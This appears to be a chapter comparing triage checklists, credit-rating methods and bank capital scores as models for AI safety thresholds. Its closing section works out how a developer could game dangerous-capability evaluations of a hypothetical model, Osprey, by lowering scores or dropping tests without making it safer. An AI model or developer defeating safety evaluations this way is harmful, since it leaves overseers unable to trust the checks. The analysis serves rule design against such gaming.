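Trauma specialists call a miss under-triage and a false alarm over-triage. The American College of Surgeons' targets are at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage. As Newgard and colleagues define them:

- under-triage = seriously injured patients taken to non-trauma hospitals ÷ all seriously injured patients
- over-triage = patients with minor or moderate injuries taken to trauma centres ÷ all patients with minor or moderate injuries

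Some studies divide the same errors by a different total. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covers 281,268 injured adults in Ontario, and its error counts can be divided by either total.

| Error | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23,597 seriously injured patients who first went to a non-trauma hospital | All 37,174 seriously injured patients | 63.5% |
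| The same 23,597 | All 227,398 patients who first went to a non-trauma hospital | 10.4% |
| 28,494 patients with minor injuries who went straight to a trauma centre | All 232,295 patients with minor injuries | 12.3% |
| The same 28,494 | All 53,870 patients who went straight to a trauma centre | 52.9% |

Ontario easily meets the over-triage target with one denominator but misses it with the other. Crews are not responsible for all of the 63.5%, because some patients probably made their own way to hospital and others lived far from any trauma centre.

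The choice of denominator can decide whether a system seems to meet the 5% target. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* examined when Swedish hospital staff call out a full trauma team. Under the old criteria, staff failed to call one for 50 of 93 seriously injured patients (53.8%). Those 50 were only 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who did not get a full team, most of whom did not need one.

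The targets are controversial. In *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026) estimated that 3.1% of injured adults whom English ambulances took to hospital had major trauma, meaning that they would benefit from fast trauma-centre care. Among 1,000 such patients, a system that only just met both targets would miss one or two of the 31 with major trauma and send 339 others to a trauma centre needlessly. Fuller and colleagues think such accuracy is unrealistic in the field, and cite economic evaluations that favour fewer false alarms even if more patients with major trauma are missed.

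Newgard and colleagues defend putting the avoidance of under-triage first because under-triage is associated with more deaths. This argument is weaker for older patients because the evidence is mixed on whether top-level trauma centres improve their survival. If the benefit is small, under-triage does them little harm. The prevailing view is still that crews should take them to these centres until the evidence is clearer.

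### Measured performance

Most studies call an injury serious if the patient's Injury Severity Score is at least 16. Hospital staff rate injuries from 1 to 6, take the highest rating in each of the three worst-injured body regions, and add the squares. A single injury rated 4 therefore reaches 16, while one rated 3 scores only 9.

*Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines* (2015) tested how crews used an earlier version of the checklist. The researchers enrolled 53,487 patients in two states and sampled 17,633 of them for the main analysis. Sensitivity was 66.2%, so the checklist's under-triage rate was about 34%, nearly seven times the target. Specificity was 87.8%, so its over-triage rate was about 12%, a third of what the target allows. Only about one in seven patients who met the criteria was seriously injured.

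Sensitivity fell from 87.4% in children to 51.8% in older adults. The checklist did better at finding patients who needed critical treatment within 24 hours, with a sensitivity of 80.1%, but it still missed about one in five of them.

*Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9%. Differences in patients, definitions and denominators probably explain much of that range. The 2021 panel revised the checklist partly to reduce under-triage, but Newgard and colleagues list how well the revised version performs among the questions for future research.

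### Injuries the checklist does not cover

An any-one trigger can miss many patients even with about 30 criteria, because most criteria find only a small share of them. In the studies that Newgard and colleagues reviewed, a systolic pressure below 90 identified 19% of seriously injured patients, and a very slow or fast breathing rate identified 13%. If the two were independent, together they would find 1 − 0.81 × 0.87 = 30%, and a long list of such criteria would find nearly everyone. In practice, all the injury patterns and vital signs in earlier versions together found less than half, presumably because many of the criteria respond to the same patients, such as those in shock.

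In the English records studied by Fuller and colleagues, the 928 adults with major trauma had a median systolic blood pressure of 138, a median pulse of 85 and a median oxygen saturation of 97%. Their median score for consciousness was the highest possible. More than a third had fallen less than a metre.

The triage criteria most clearly miss older people who fall at home. A threshold of systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg identifies only 4–5% of seriously injured older adults. The guideline raises the threshold to 110 from age 65, which identifies 13–29% with a specificity of 83–93%. *CDC field triage criteria accurately predicts outcomes in high impact trauma* found that outcomes differed between the "minor" and "moderate" triage categories only when falls were excluded. Most of those falls were low-impact and among older people.

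Adding criteria to a checklist may help little if they cover injuries it already catches well. Suppose that, of 100 seriously injured people, 60 were in crashes, stabbings or high falls, and 40 were older people who fell at home. A checklist that finds 85% of the first group and 20% of the second finds 51 + 8 = 59 people. A new criterion that catches half of those missed in the first group adds four or five people, while one that catches half of the missed home falls adds 16. Similarly, an AI developer with many biology tests and no hacking test would gain more from adding a hacking test than another biology test.

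Filling the gap can produce many false alarms. In the English study, 36% of adults with major trauma had fallen less than a metre, but so had 73% of those without it. Using a low fall alone as a trigger would therefore be about twice as likely to flag a patient without major trauma as one with it. The American guideline also requires a significant blow to the head, and leaves the decision to the crew. *Evaluation of elderly specific pre-hospital trauma triage criteria* describes Ohio's separate criteria for older people, which count a fall from any height, even from standing, if the patient also shows signs of brain injury, such as blurred vision or a severe headache. Both rules are small all-of triggers inside an any-one trigger.

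Researchers in Seoul used machine learning to set new limits by age. Their study, *Redefining Trauma Triage for Elderly Adults*, reports that sensitivity for patients who later needed intensive care rose from 54.1% to 72.8%. They tuned the limits with a measure that favours sensitivity, so part of the gain may come from accepting more false alarms.

### Checklists and scores on the same patients

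Fuller and colleagues applied 22 triage rules to the ambulance records of the same 2,607 adults. They left out criteria that depend on a crew's discretion.

| Rule | How it works | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US checklist, 2011 version | Any-one trigger | 43% | 88% |
| MGAP | Sum of points for cause of injury, consciousness, age and blood pressure | 31% | 85% |
| CRAMS | Sum of points for circulation, breathing, abdomen, movement and speech | 33% | 94% |
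| MATTS specific | New rule by expert consensus | 37% | 95% |
| MATTS balanced | New rule by expert consensus | 58% | 87% |

The checklist did better than MGAP on both measures. Compared with CRAMS, it would identify three more of the 31 major trauma cases among 1,000 ordinary patients, but send 57 more people to a trauma centre needlessly. These older scores therefore lack the clear advantage that the ward score NEWS had over single-sign criteria. One likely reason is that in many severe injuries the danger is concentrated in one place, as it was in the Oslo patients with a single failing organ.

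The balanced MATTS rule had a sensitivity for major trauma 15 percentage points higher than the US checklist, with almost the same specificity. The results also depend on the definition of major trauma. Fuller and colleagues report a sensitivity of 70% for the US checklist when they defined it as an Injury Severity Score of at least 16 instead of using their own definition.

A learned score can use more information than these simple sums. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* (Gulickx, Lokerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 51,001 Dutch patients and tested on 29,737 from another region. The model estimates the chance of serious injury from age, vital signs, the cause of the injury, the body regions that seem badly hurt and the urgency of the call.

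| Decision in the test region | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Where crews actually took patients | 29.6% | 13.4% |
| Model with a stricter alarm line | 14.8% | 35% |
| Model with a looser alarm line | 8.7% | 50% |

With the stricter line, the model would have found 136 more of the 920 seriously injured patients but caused about 6,200 more needless trips, or 46 for each extra patient found. The table does not show whether the model would do better than the crews at the same rate of over-triage. Even with 50% over-triage, it misses the American target of 5% under-triage.

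Unlike an earlier Dutch model, this one can also make a prediction when readings are missing. This removes one practical advantage of a checklist, although Gulickx and colleagues warn that predictions may be less precise when many readings are missing.

### Crew judgement as a trigger and a veto

The yellow list ends with "If concerned, take to a trauma center", which makes a crew's concern a trigger by itself. Newgard and colleagues found mixed evidence on how well crews judge injuries, and think this depends on training and experience. Fuller and colleagues cite evidence that judgement generally improves sensitivity but slightly reduces specificity.

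The earlier Dutch model was part of a phone and tablet app that recommended a higher-level trauma centre if the model's estimate passed a threshold or if the crew thought the patient needed one. Crews could ignore the recommendation, so it took effect only if they agreed. Lokerman, van Rein and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of Prehospital Triage of Adult Patients With Traumatic Injuries*, linked 597 uses of the app to hospital records.

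| Decision | Seriously injured patients sent to a higher-level centre | Other patients sent there |
|---|---|---|
| App's advice | 60 of 60 | 376 of 537 (70%) |
| Crew's final choice | 51 of 60 (85%) | 202 of 537 (38%) |

The model alone recommended a higher-level centre for 415 patients, and crew judgement added only 21. Crews had a much larger effect by refusing the app's advice. They followed about half of its recommendations of a higher-level centre, which nearly halved the false alarms but missed nine seriously injured people. Crews' entries also affected the model's estimate. When researchers filled in the same cases from the written records, the model recommended a higher-level centre for 348 patients instead of 415, mainly because crews had sometimes marked body regions that had only minor injuries.

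Across the 80,738 patients in the study, under-triage fell from 31.8% before the app's introduction to 26.8% afterwards, while over-triage stayed at about 20%. The app may not explain all of the improvement, because the programme also taught crews about under-triage. Crews submitted only 978 results from the app, although they often forgot to send them. The improvement was clear in only one of the two ambulance regions, the one that had accepted more over-triage when setting its threshold.

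Ontario's experience suggests that such gains can fade. Under its old rule for vital signs and consciousness, a patient needed either very low consciousness or two of four warning signs. In 2015 the province replaced this with an any-one trigger and changed many other criteria. Tillmann and colleagues found that under-triage immediately fell by 15%, with no matching rise in over-triage. Under-triage then rose by 2.4% a year, a rate that would cancel the improvement in about seven years. They suspect that crews gradually returned to relying on their own impression of who was badly hurt, and suggest giving crews regular feedback on their decisions.

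## Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The three largest agencies are Moody's, S&P and Fitch. S&P and Fitch grade borrowers from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to D, which means default. Moody's has a parallel scale that begins Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B. Most grades have three steps, called notches, such as A+, A and A- (A1, A2 and A3 at Moody's). Debt rated BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or better is "investment grade".

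Laws and contracts attach duties to credit ratings, such as requiring a bank to hold a certain amount of capital against a bond. A miss is a good rating for a borrower that will default, and a false alarm is a poor rating for a sound borrower. A rating agency has time to study a borrower's accounts, while an ambulance crew has only minutes to decide, so the agency can use a weighted score, caps and a committee's judgement in the same decision.

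### A carmaker's scorecard

Moody's *Automobile Manufacturers* (2021) sets out a weighted score for carmakers. It converts each result to a number from 0.5 (best) to 20.5 (worst). Lark Motors, an invented company, serves as an example.

| Factor | Lark's result | Score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in market share | Baa | 9 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Market position and products | A | 6 | 30% | 1.80 |
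| Profit margin | 11.5% | 6 | 20% | 1.20 |
| Debt ÷ yearly earnings | 2 | 6 | 10% | 0.60 |
| Cash and securities ÷ debt | 15% | 20 | 5% | 1.00 |
| Cash flow after dividends ÷ debt | 30% | 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| Free cash flow ÷ debt | 15% | 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| Profit ÷ interest | 9 | 6 | 5% | 0.30 |
| Financial policy | A | 6 | 10% | 0.60 |

For the financial ratios, Moody's interpolates within bands. A margin of 10% to 13% earns an A, which covers scores from 7.5 down to 4.5, so Lark's 11.5% scores 6. Lark's weighted scores add up to 7.3, which falls in the A3 range (above 6.5 and up to 7.5).

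Lark has so little cash that its cash ratio falls in the lowest band. If it had cash worth 105% of its debt, that ratio would score 6 instead of 20, but the total would fall only to 6.6, which is still A3. The ratio barely affects the total because its weight is 5% and the carmaker scorecard gives no extra weight to weak factors.

Moody's does not expect its scorecard to match every actual rating, and it considers liquidity (a company's access to cash when it needs it) separately. The committee that sets the final rating can correct a poor weighting, but an outsider cannot calculate how much it will deduct.

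Moody's scorecard for governments uses an any-one trigger for the risk of a sudden shock. *Sovereigns* (2022) describes four such risks: political trouble, the government running short of cash, a banking crisis, and trouble paying foreign debts. The worst of the four sets the initial score for the whole group. A country that scores Aa on three risks and Ba on the fourth gets an initial group score of Ba, whereas an equal-weight average would give it A1.

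Taking the worst score makes sense if any one of these shocks could cause a default, but one overly pessimistic assessment can then lower the whole group's score.

### From an anchor to a cap

S&P starts with a table instead of a sum. Under S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2024), analysts rate a company's business risk from 1 (excellent) to 6 (vulnerable), based on its industry, countries and competitive position. They also rate its financial risk from 1 (minimal) to 6 (highly leveraged), based on its debts and cash flow. The two ratings together give a starting grade called the anchor. Part of the table looks like this, with lower-case letters because these grades leave out any outside support:

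| Business risk | Minimal financial risk | Intermediate | Highly leveraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | aaa or aa+ | a+ or a | bbb- or bb+ |
| Strong | aa or aa- | a- or bbb+ | bb |
| Vulnerable | bb- | bb- or b+ | b- |

No fixed set of weights would produce this table, because moving from minimal to high debt lowers an excellent business's anchor by nine notches but a vulnerable one's by only three. A vulnerable business also can't get an anchor above bb-, however little it owes, so the table already works partly as a cap.

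Suppose S&P rates Lark's business strong and its financial risk intermediate. Lark is near the top of the "strong" range, so its anchor is a-. Analysts then apply five modifiers: diversification, capital structure, financial policy, liquidity, and management and governance. Moderate diversification raises Lark one notch to a, and the others leave it there. Finally, analysts compare Lark's overall credit profile with those of its peers and may raise or lower the result by one notch.

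Suppose a large loan falls due soon and Lark can't easily refinance it. If S&P judges the company's liquidity "less than adequate", it caps the grade at bb+, five notches lower and below investment grade. If it judges liquidity "weak", the cap is b-, ten notches lower. No other modifier can lift the company above the cap. S&P (2014) explains that, unlike most other factors, a lack of liquidity can make an otherwise healthy company default.

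That is a good reason for an override, because a profitable factory does not help a company that cannot pay a bill due tomorrow. But S&P's liquidity assessment is partly a qualitative judgment of matters such as bank relationships, and a mistake in it would lower Lark's rating by five notches. Under Moody's carmaker scorecard, the much larger difference between a very poor cash ratio and a good one didn't change the result. Where a single item can cause failure, the designer has to choose between the risk that an override magnifies a mistaken assessment and the risk that a weighted score hides a serious weakness.

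A government's rating works as a looser cap on the ratings of companies in its country. Moody's (2026) rates most domestic borrowers at or below their government because borrowers and government share many of the same risks in a crisis. It makes exceptions where it expects smaller losses on a company's debt than on the government's.

### Rules for two, three or more ratings

Banks often hold debt that several agencies have rated. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* (2019), part of an international standard for bank capital, sets out which rating a bank must use. That rating determines the debt's risk weight, and a higher weight means the bank must hold more capital. For $100 million of a company's short-term debt, the bank adds $20 million to its risk-weighted assets if the rating is in the top class, $50 million in the second, $100 million in the third and $150 million below that.

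If there is only one rating, the bank uses it. If two ratings imply different risk weights, the bank uses the higher weight, which corresponds to the worse rating. If there are three or more ratings, it uses the higher of the two lowest weights, which corresponds to the second-best rating. Debt with one top-class and one second-class rating therefore counts as $50 million, but another top-class rating would reduce it to $20 million.

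Together, these rules form a k-of-n rule in which k depends on the number of agencies. Suppose each agency rates a bond either "safe" or "risky", and the agencies make errors independently, at the same rates as Heron's tests. The table also includes a hypothetical investor guideline that accepts the best available rating.

| Rule | Heavier charge applies if | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
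| One rating | That agency says "risky" | 20% | 10% |
| Two ratings, worse one counts | Either says "risky" | 4% | 19% |
| Three ratings, second-best counts | At least two say "risky" | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Two ratings, best counts | Both say "risky" | 36% | 1% |
| Three ratings, best counts | All three say "risky" | 48.8% | 0.1% |

When a bond has two ratings, the Basel rule treats 18% of safe bonds as risky because of a single mistaken "risky" rating, but a single mistaken "safe" rating never clears a risky bond. When a bond has three ratings, a single mistake cannot change the outcome if the other two agencies are right. Under the best-of-three rule, a single mistaken "safe" rating clears 38% of risky bonds.

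The Basel rule becomes more lenient as agencies are added, because two "safe" ratings are enough for a bond to count as safe, however many agencies rate it. With four agencies the rule misses 18% of risky bonds, and with five it misses 26%, which is more than a single agency would miss. A majority rule would avoid this.

The Basel Committee forbids banks to "cherry-pick" among agencies or switch agencies arbitrarily. But the ban applies to banks, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Moody's discloses that most of the borrowers it rates have agreed to pay it between $1,000 and about $5 million. A borrower with one good and one bad rating can buy a third, hoping that two good ratings will override the bad one. If it could see three ratings privately and publish only the best, it would in effect face the best-of-three rule.

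The later version of the Basel standard, in effect since January 2023, allows for jurisdictions that don't let banks use agencies' ratings for regulatory purposes.

### How mortgage ratings failed together

One default does not prove a rating wrong, since even a good rating allows some chance of default. People therefore judge many ratings together. Under guidance from the BIS, which hosts the Basel Committee, supervisors should check what share of the debt in each grade defaults within three years.

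Ordinary credit ratings are informative about expected losses. Moody's estimates from past losses that each notch down raises expected losses by about 60% within investment grade and about 40% below it. Baa3, the lowest investment-grade rating, is nine notches below Aaa, so expected losses on Baa3 debt would be about 1.6⁹, or nearly 70, times those on Aaa debt.

The worst failure of credit ratings involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for it by selling its own debt in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the AAA tranche at the top loses money only after all the others are wiped out. This let mediocre loans back top-rated debt. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies. The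 pools had an average rating of BB+, but 84.1% of the rated debt was AAA, compared with 11.6% for ordinary corporate bonds.

Mass downgrades began in August 2007. By 31 July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings in the sample were intact, while 31.2% had fallen to CC and 3.9% to D. In a typical year between 1920 and 2008, about 88% of AAA corporate bonds kept their rating. The downgrades were most severe where mortgages were involved.

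| What the CDO held | AAA tranches downgraded by mid-2009 |
|---|---|
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | 63.0% |
| Company loans | 30.0% |
| Bonds | 24.0% |

The rating agencies were slow to see how far the mortgage crisis would go. Tillman (2007), who oversaw S&P's ratings business, told a Senate committee that September that there had been no widespread defaults of mortgage-backed securities.

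An AAA tranche is safe only if the loans beneath it don't all fail at once, so its rating depends heavily on how correlated their defaults are. Suppose a very large pool of small loans each has a 10% chance of default, and the AAA tranche loses money if more than 30% of them default. The bell-curve model used earlier for Heron's tests gives these results:

| Correlation between loans | Chance that the AAA tranche loses money |
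|---|---|
| 0 | Almost zero |
| 0.05 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 3.5% |

Fitch's standard for an AAA tranche was a chance of loss of at most 0.08% over seven years. An analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.05 would therefore approve the tranche. If the true correlation were 0.2, the chance of loss would be more than 100 times what the analyst calculated, even though every estimate for the individual loans was right. Using the same assumption for hundreds of deals would make hundreds of ratings too high, and a nationwide fall in house prices would expose the errors all at once.

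Witt (2010), a former managing director at Moody's, testified that the model Moody's used in 2000 for CDOs of asset-backed securities treated defaults as independent. According to Griffin and Tang, Moody's allowed for correlation through a "diversity score" and adopted simulation in 2004. The other two agencies had always simulated correlated defaults, so including correlation in a model was not enough unless it was set high enough.

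Besides correlation, Griffin and Tang list lax lending, mortgage fraud and coding errors as possible causes. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that virtually nobody had anticipated what was happening. Griffin and Tang doubt that bad luck explains what happened, because market prices from 2003 to 2005 implied that losses of 35% would occur about once in 763 years. But those prices are weak evidence, because investors may have made the same mistake as the agencies.

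### Adjustments beyond the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang mainly asked whether the agency followed its own model. For each CDO, the model gave a loss rate so unlikely to be exceeded that debt protected against losses up to that rate qualified for AAA. If the rate was 30%, the remaining 70% of the CDO could be rated AAA. Griffin and Tang subtracted the AAA share the model allowed from the share the agency actually rated AAA, and called the difference an adjustment.

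The adjustments averaged 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of them were upward. They were largest in the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, where that share was 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. On a $500 million deal, that would turn $213 million of AAA debt into $347 million. In the fifth with the largest share, the adjustment was close to zero.

The agency also relaxed the standard it used in the model. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs that closed before April 2007 met its published AAA limit on the probability of default, while 92.4% met only the AA limit. This added just 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share. After that date, most new deals complied exactly with the published standard, but follow-up reports on older deals still used the looser one. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would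 on average have been rated BBB, a difference in value of $86 billion across the sample.

Agencies defend such departures as judgement. Under their published methods, a committee decides the rating and may depart from the model. The model leaves out the quality of a CDO's manager, the CDO's legal documents and some kinds of insurance. S&P told Congress in 2008 that committees always decided its ratings and brought broader experience than one person would. Its president added that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers.

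The defence is sound in principle. Moody's would be wrong to give Lark an A3 just because the formula produced that rating. An unusually low model result may also be partly an error, which would justify larger adjustments for the CDOs with the lowest results. But if the adjustments were justified, adjusted CDOs should have done about as well as the others, whereas Griffin and Tang found that CDOs with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades. Manager experience, insurance and other credit protection didn't explain the adjustments either. The version published in 2012 reports that the adjustments led to increasingly large AAA tranches over time. The judgement made the ratings less accurate, though this does not prove bad faith.

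S&P also loosened its rule for combining test results. A CDO's underwriter, the bank that arranges and sells it, tests each tranche under many scenarios (64, for example) that combine different interest rates, recoveries and default timings. S&P originally based an AAA rating on the worst result, so a single failed scenario blocked it. In June 2006 it switched to the fifth percentile, which would let a tranche fail about three of 64 scenarios and still get the rating. A month earlier, according to exhibits from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, an S&P employee had relayed a banker's argument for waiving "the one failing run" on a deal.

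The email does not show that pressure from bankers caused the change. There was also a statistical case for the change, since the old rule became stricter with every added scenario. But S&P made the change when lending was at its loosest, and it could now disregard the most severe scenarios.

### Shopping for ratings, or matching a rival

Underwriters had a strong reason to seek a lenient agency, because the sale of a CDO often depended on getting a particular rating. The agencies gave away their software, so an underwriter could estimate the rating before requesting it. If the underwriter and the agency disagreed, the underwriter could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

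Choosing the most lenient agency is called rating shopping. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares it with catering, in which an agency loosens its own judgement to match a rival. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Shopping alone should have produced the opposite result, because the other agency had presumably refused to give a AAA to tranches with only one rating. The agencies also adjusted their results upward when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

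The Basel rule for two ratings reduces misses from 20% to 4% only if the agencies err independently. If each agency moves towards the more lenient of the two, the second rating adds little protection, and investors, who did pay more for CDOs with two ratings, may trust it too much.

Evidence on reform is mixed. Griffin and Tang cite Cheng and Neamtiu, who found that bond ratings became more accurate and timely after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate accounting. They also cite Becker and Milbourn, who argue that more competition between agencies made ratings worse. Competition normally hurts sellers of bad products, but here the borrower pays for the rating and wants a high one.

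The same incentive remained after the crisis. In a case against Duka, who worked on S&P's ratings of commercial mortgage securities, SEC staff alleged that S&P had adopted a less conservative assumption than its published method required. They said the change raised ratings and brought in more business. Before the change, S&P had been hired to rate only one such deal in 2010. If the allegation is true, investors could not have seen that the rule S&P applied differed from the one it published.

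### When a downgrade makes the borrower weaker

A cliff effect occurs when a small change in a rating triggers a large obligation. Suppose Lark, a carmaker, owes $4 billion and has $600 million in cash. Its loan contracts require it to hand over $500 million as security if its rating drops below investment grade. S&P judges its liquidity less than adequate and caps its rating at bb+, one notch below investment grade, so Lark must hand over the $500 million and has $100 million left. S&P may now judge its liquidity weak and cap its rating at b-. The first downgrade would then have caused the second, even though Lark's cars are selling as well as before.

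A mistaken downgrade can drive a sound borrower into the default it predicted. An agency that foresees this may delay a justified downgrade, so trying to avoid false alarms can lead to missed warnings.

English water companies face an any-one trigger that abruptly restricts their dividends. In a report on Kemble, the holding company of Thames Water, Moody's (2023) explains that a water company may not pay dividends without the regulator's consent if any one agency rates it Baa3 with a negative outlook, or lower. From April 2025, the regulator raised the threshold by one notch, to Baa2 with a negative outlook. The rule protects a struggling water company by keeping cash inside it, but one unusually strict agency is enough to weaken a parent that relies on those dividends to pay its own lenders.

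AI safeguards carry less of this risk because better protection does not make a model more dangerous. But a duty that stopped all sales could leave a developer without enough money for security.

Contracts can avoid a sudden jump in a duty by raising it in steps, but this helps little when an override can move the rating several notches in a day. If Lark's lenders asked for $100 million for each notch below A, Lark could easily absorb an ordinary one-notch downgrade. But the liquidity cap takes Lark down five notches at once, from a to bb+, so the lenders would still ask for $500 million.

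## How the assessed party can game each rule

An assessed party games a rule when it changes the measured result, the choice of test or the rule itself while the danger stays the same. For example, a borrower that shops for a lenient rating agency gets a better rating without becoming more likely to repay. The best way to game a rule depends on whether it is an any-one trigger, an all-of trigger or a weighted score.

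Under an any-one trigger, each extra test can only add another way to trigger the obligations, so a developer gains by removing a test, narrowing it or never running it. Under an all-of trigger, the developer can avoid the obligations by keeping just one condition unmet, and it can pick the easiest. Under a weighted score, it gains most by making the changes that lower the total fastest and stopping just below the cut-off, just as a Canadian department can collect the easiest mitigation points until it earns the deduction.

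### The same budget against each rule

Suppose Heron's developer trains a second model, Osprey, that really is dangerous. Osprey scores 70 on the quiz, 53 in the novice trial and 52 in the expert rating, above the respective alarm lines of 60, 50 and 50. Its weighted sum is 14 + 26.5 + 15.6 = 56.1, above the cut-off of 50, so all three rules impose the duty.

The developer has seven staff-weeks to spend on changing these results without making Osprey safer. A week's work lowers the quiz score by 5 points, the trial score by 1 or the expert rating by 2. In the last column of the table, the developer can also spend a week persuading reviewers to drop one test, and a missing result counts as no sign of danger.

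| Rule | Cheapest way to avoid the duty by lowering scores | Weeks needed | Weeks needed if the developer may drop one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-of trigger | Expert rating down to 49 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weighted score | Quiz down to 39 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Any-one trigger | All three scores below their lines | 7.7 | 4.7 |

The all-of trigger is by far the easiest to defeat. Against the weighted score, the developer spends all its time on the quiz, even though the quiz has the smallest weight, because a week on it takes 5 × 0.2 = 1 point off the sum, compared with 0.6 for the expert rating and 0.5 for the trial. This brings the sum down to 49.9, just below the cut-off.

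The any-one trigger is the only rule the developer cannot defeat by spending seven weeks lowering scores. If the developer can drop the novice trial, though, it can defeat the trigger in 4.7 weeks. The trigger is also hard to defeat here because Osprey set off three alarms. Heron set off only one, which its developer could have silenced in 2.6 weeks.

### What economic theory recommends

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in pay, in which an employee divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. If the tasks compete for the same effort, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. In the simplest case, where the employee finds an hour on either of two tasks equally burdensome, even a tiny bonus for one leads the employee to put no effort into the other. The employer may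 then do better to pay a fixed wage, even if one task can be measured well. This assumes that the employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

For AI, the closest equivalent of a fixed wage is a duty that applies to every model regardless of its scores. Developers then gain nothing from a low score, but they must apply safeguards to many harmless models. Such a blanket duty is easier to justify if it requires cheap safeguards than if it requires a halt in development.

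Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommend a less drastic answer: a decision-maker should commit to relying on the data less than seems best. A small example shows why. Suppose real danger varies between models with a variance of 1. If a regulator puts weight b on a score, each developer lowers its score by b times its own skill at gaming, which also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to danger. Once the regulator has corrected for the average amount of gaming, its mean squared error is

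(1 − b)² + b⁴

Trusting the score fully (b = 1) gives an error of 1, no better than ignoring it. A regulator who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data ends up at b = 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Committing to b = 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29, because developers then game less. This works only if the regulator can resist using the data fully once it has them. It also matters only because developers differ in skill. If they all gamed equally, the regulator could add the same amount back to every score.

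Another approach is to hide the rule. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker who privately knows which of two tasks is easier. A worker who is unsure how much each task will count spreads effort more evenly but bears more risk. Secrecy is more attractive when the employer needs both tasks done and the worker dislikes risk.

Suppose a regulator runs all three of Osprey's tests and then draws one at random to decide the outcome. In seven weeks, a developer can bring any two scores below their lines but not all three, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the duty applies. That chance might deter a cautious developer from gaming the tests, but a bold one would accept it. The draw also wastes information, since an honest developer's dangerous model that exceeded the line on only one test would avoid the duty two times out of three.

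### The systemic-importance score for large banks

The strongest evidence on how organisations respond to a weighted score comes from banking. Regulators make a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, hold extra capital because its failure could damage the whole financial system. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) lists 13 indicators, grouped into five categories that each carry 20% of the weight.

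| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-border activity | Claims, liabilities |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities within the financial system, securities outstanding |
| Substitutability (how hard the bank would be to replace) | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting, trading volume |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale |

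For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks, then multiply by the indicator's weight and by 10,000. A bank with 2% of the total on every indicator would score 200. The US version, which the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes, has 12 indicators and these bands:

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
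|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

US G-SIBs also calculate a second score. It replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, such as overnight loans from other institutions, and uses fixed multipliers instead of sample totals. The larger of the two resulting surcharges applies, so to reduce its surcharge a bank has to lower the score that produces the larger one.

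For a bank with $1.5 trillion in risk-weighted assets, crossing a threshold that raises its capital requirement by half a percentage point means holding $7.5 billion more capital. Most of the indicators record only what the bank held on 31 December, so it can lower its score by shrinking for a few days around that date, a practice regulators call window dressing.

### Smaller at the end of the year

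The Federal Reserve has observed that banks' second scores tend to cluster just below the top of a band, especially at year-end. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) measured how American G-SIBs' indicators change in the fourth quarter. The face value of over-the-counter derivatives, which banks trade privately with one another and with clients, fell by a statistically significant 13.4%. Total exposures, the measure of size, fell by 0.8%, which could be chance.

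We would expect this from the Osprey example. A bank can cancel or postpone derivatives at little cost, while shrinking its whole balance sheet means turning away customers. Suppose a bank holds 6% of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives, which have a third of the complexity weight. They contribute 0.06 × 0.0667 × 10,000 = 40 points to its score, so a 13.4% cut removes about 5. That doesn't change the capital requirement of a bank at 280, but it takes a bank at 234 down to 229 and lowers its requirement by half a percentage point.

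Business may also slow in December for reasons unrelated to the surcharges. But *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2021) reports that the drop in derivatives was larger at G-SIBs than at other banks and grew after the surcharges began. Interest rate swaps accounted for most of the drop. Nobody can make the same before-and-after comparison for the whole score, because quarterly figures for the full set of indicators are available only for the period after the surcharges began.

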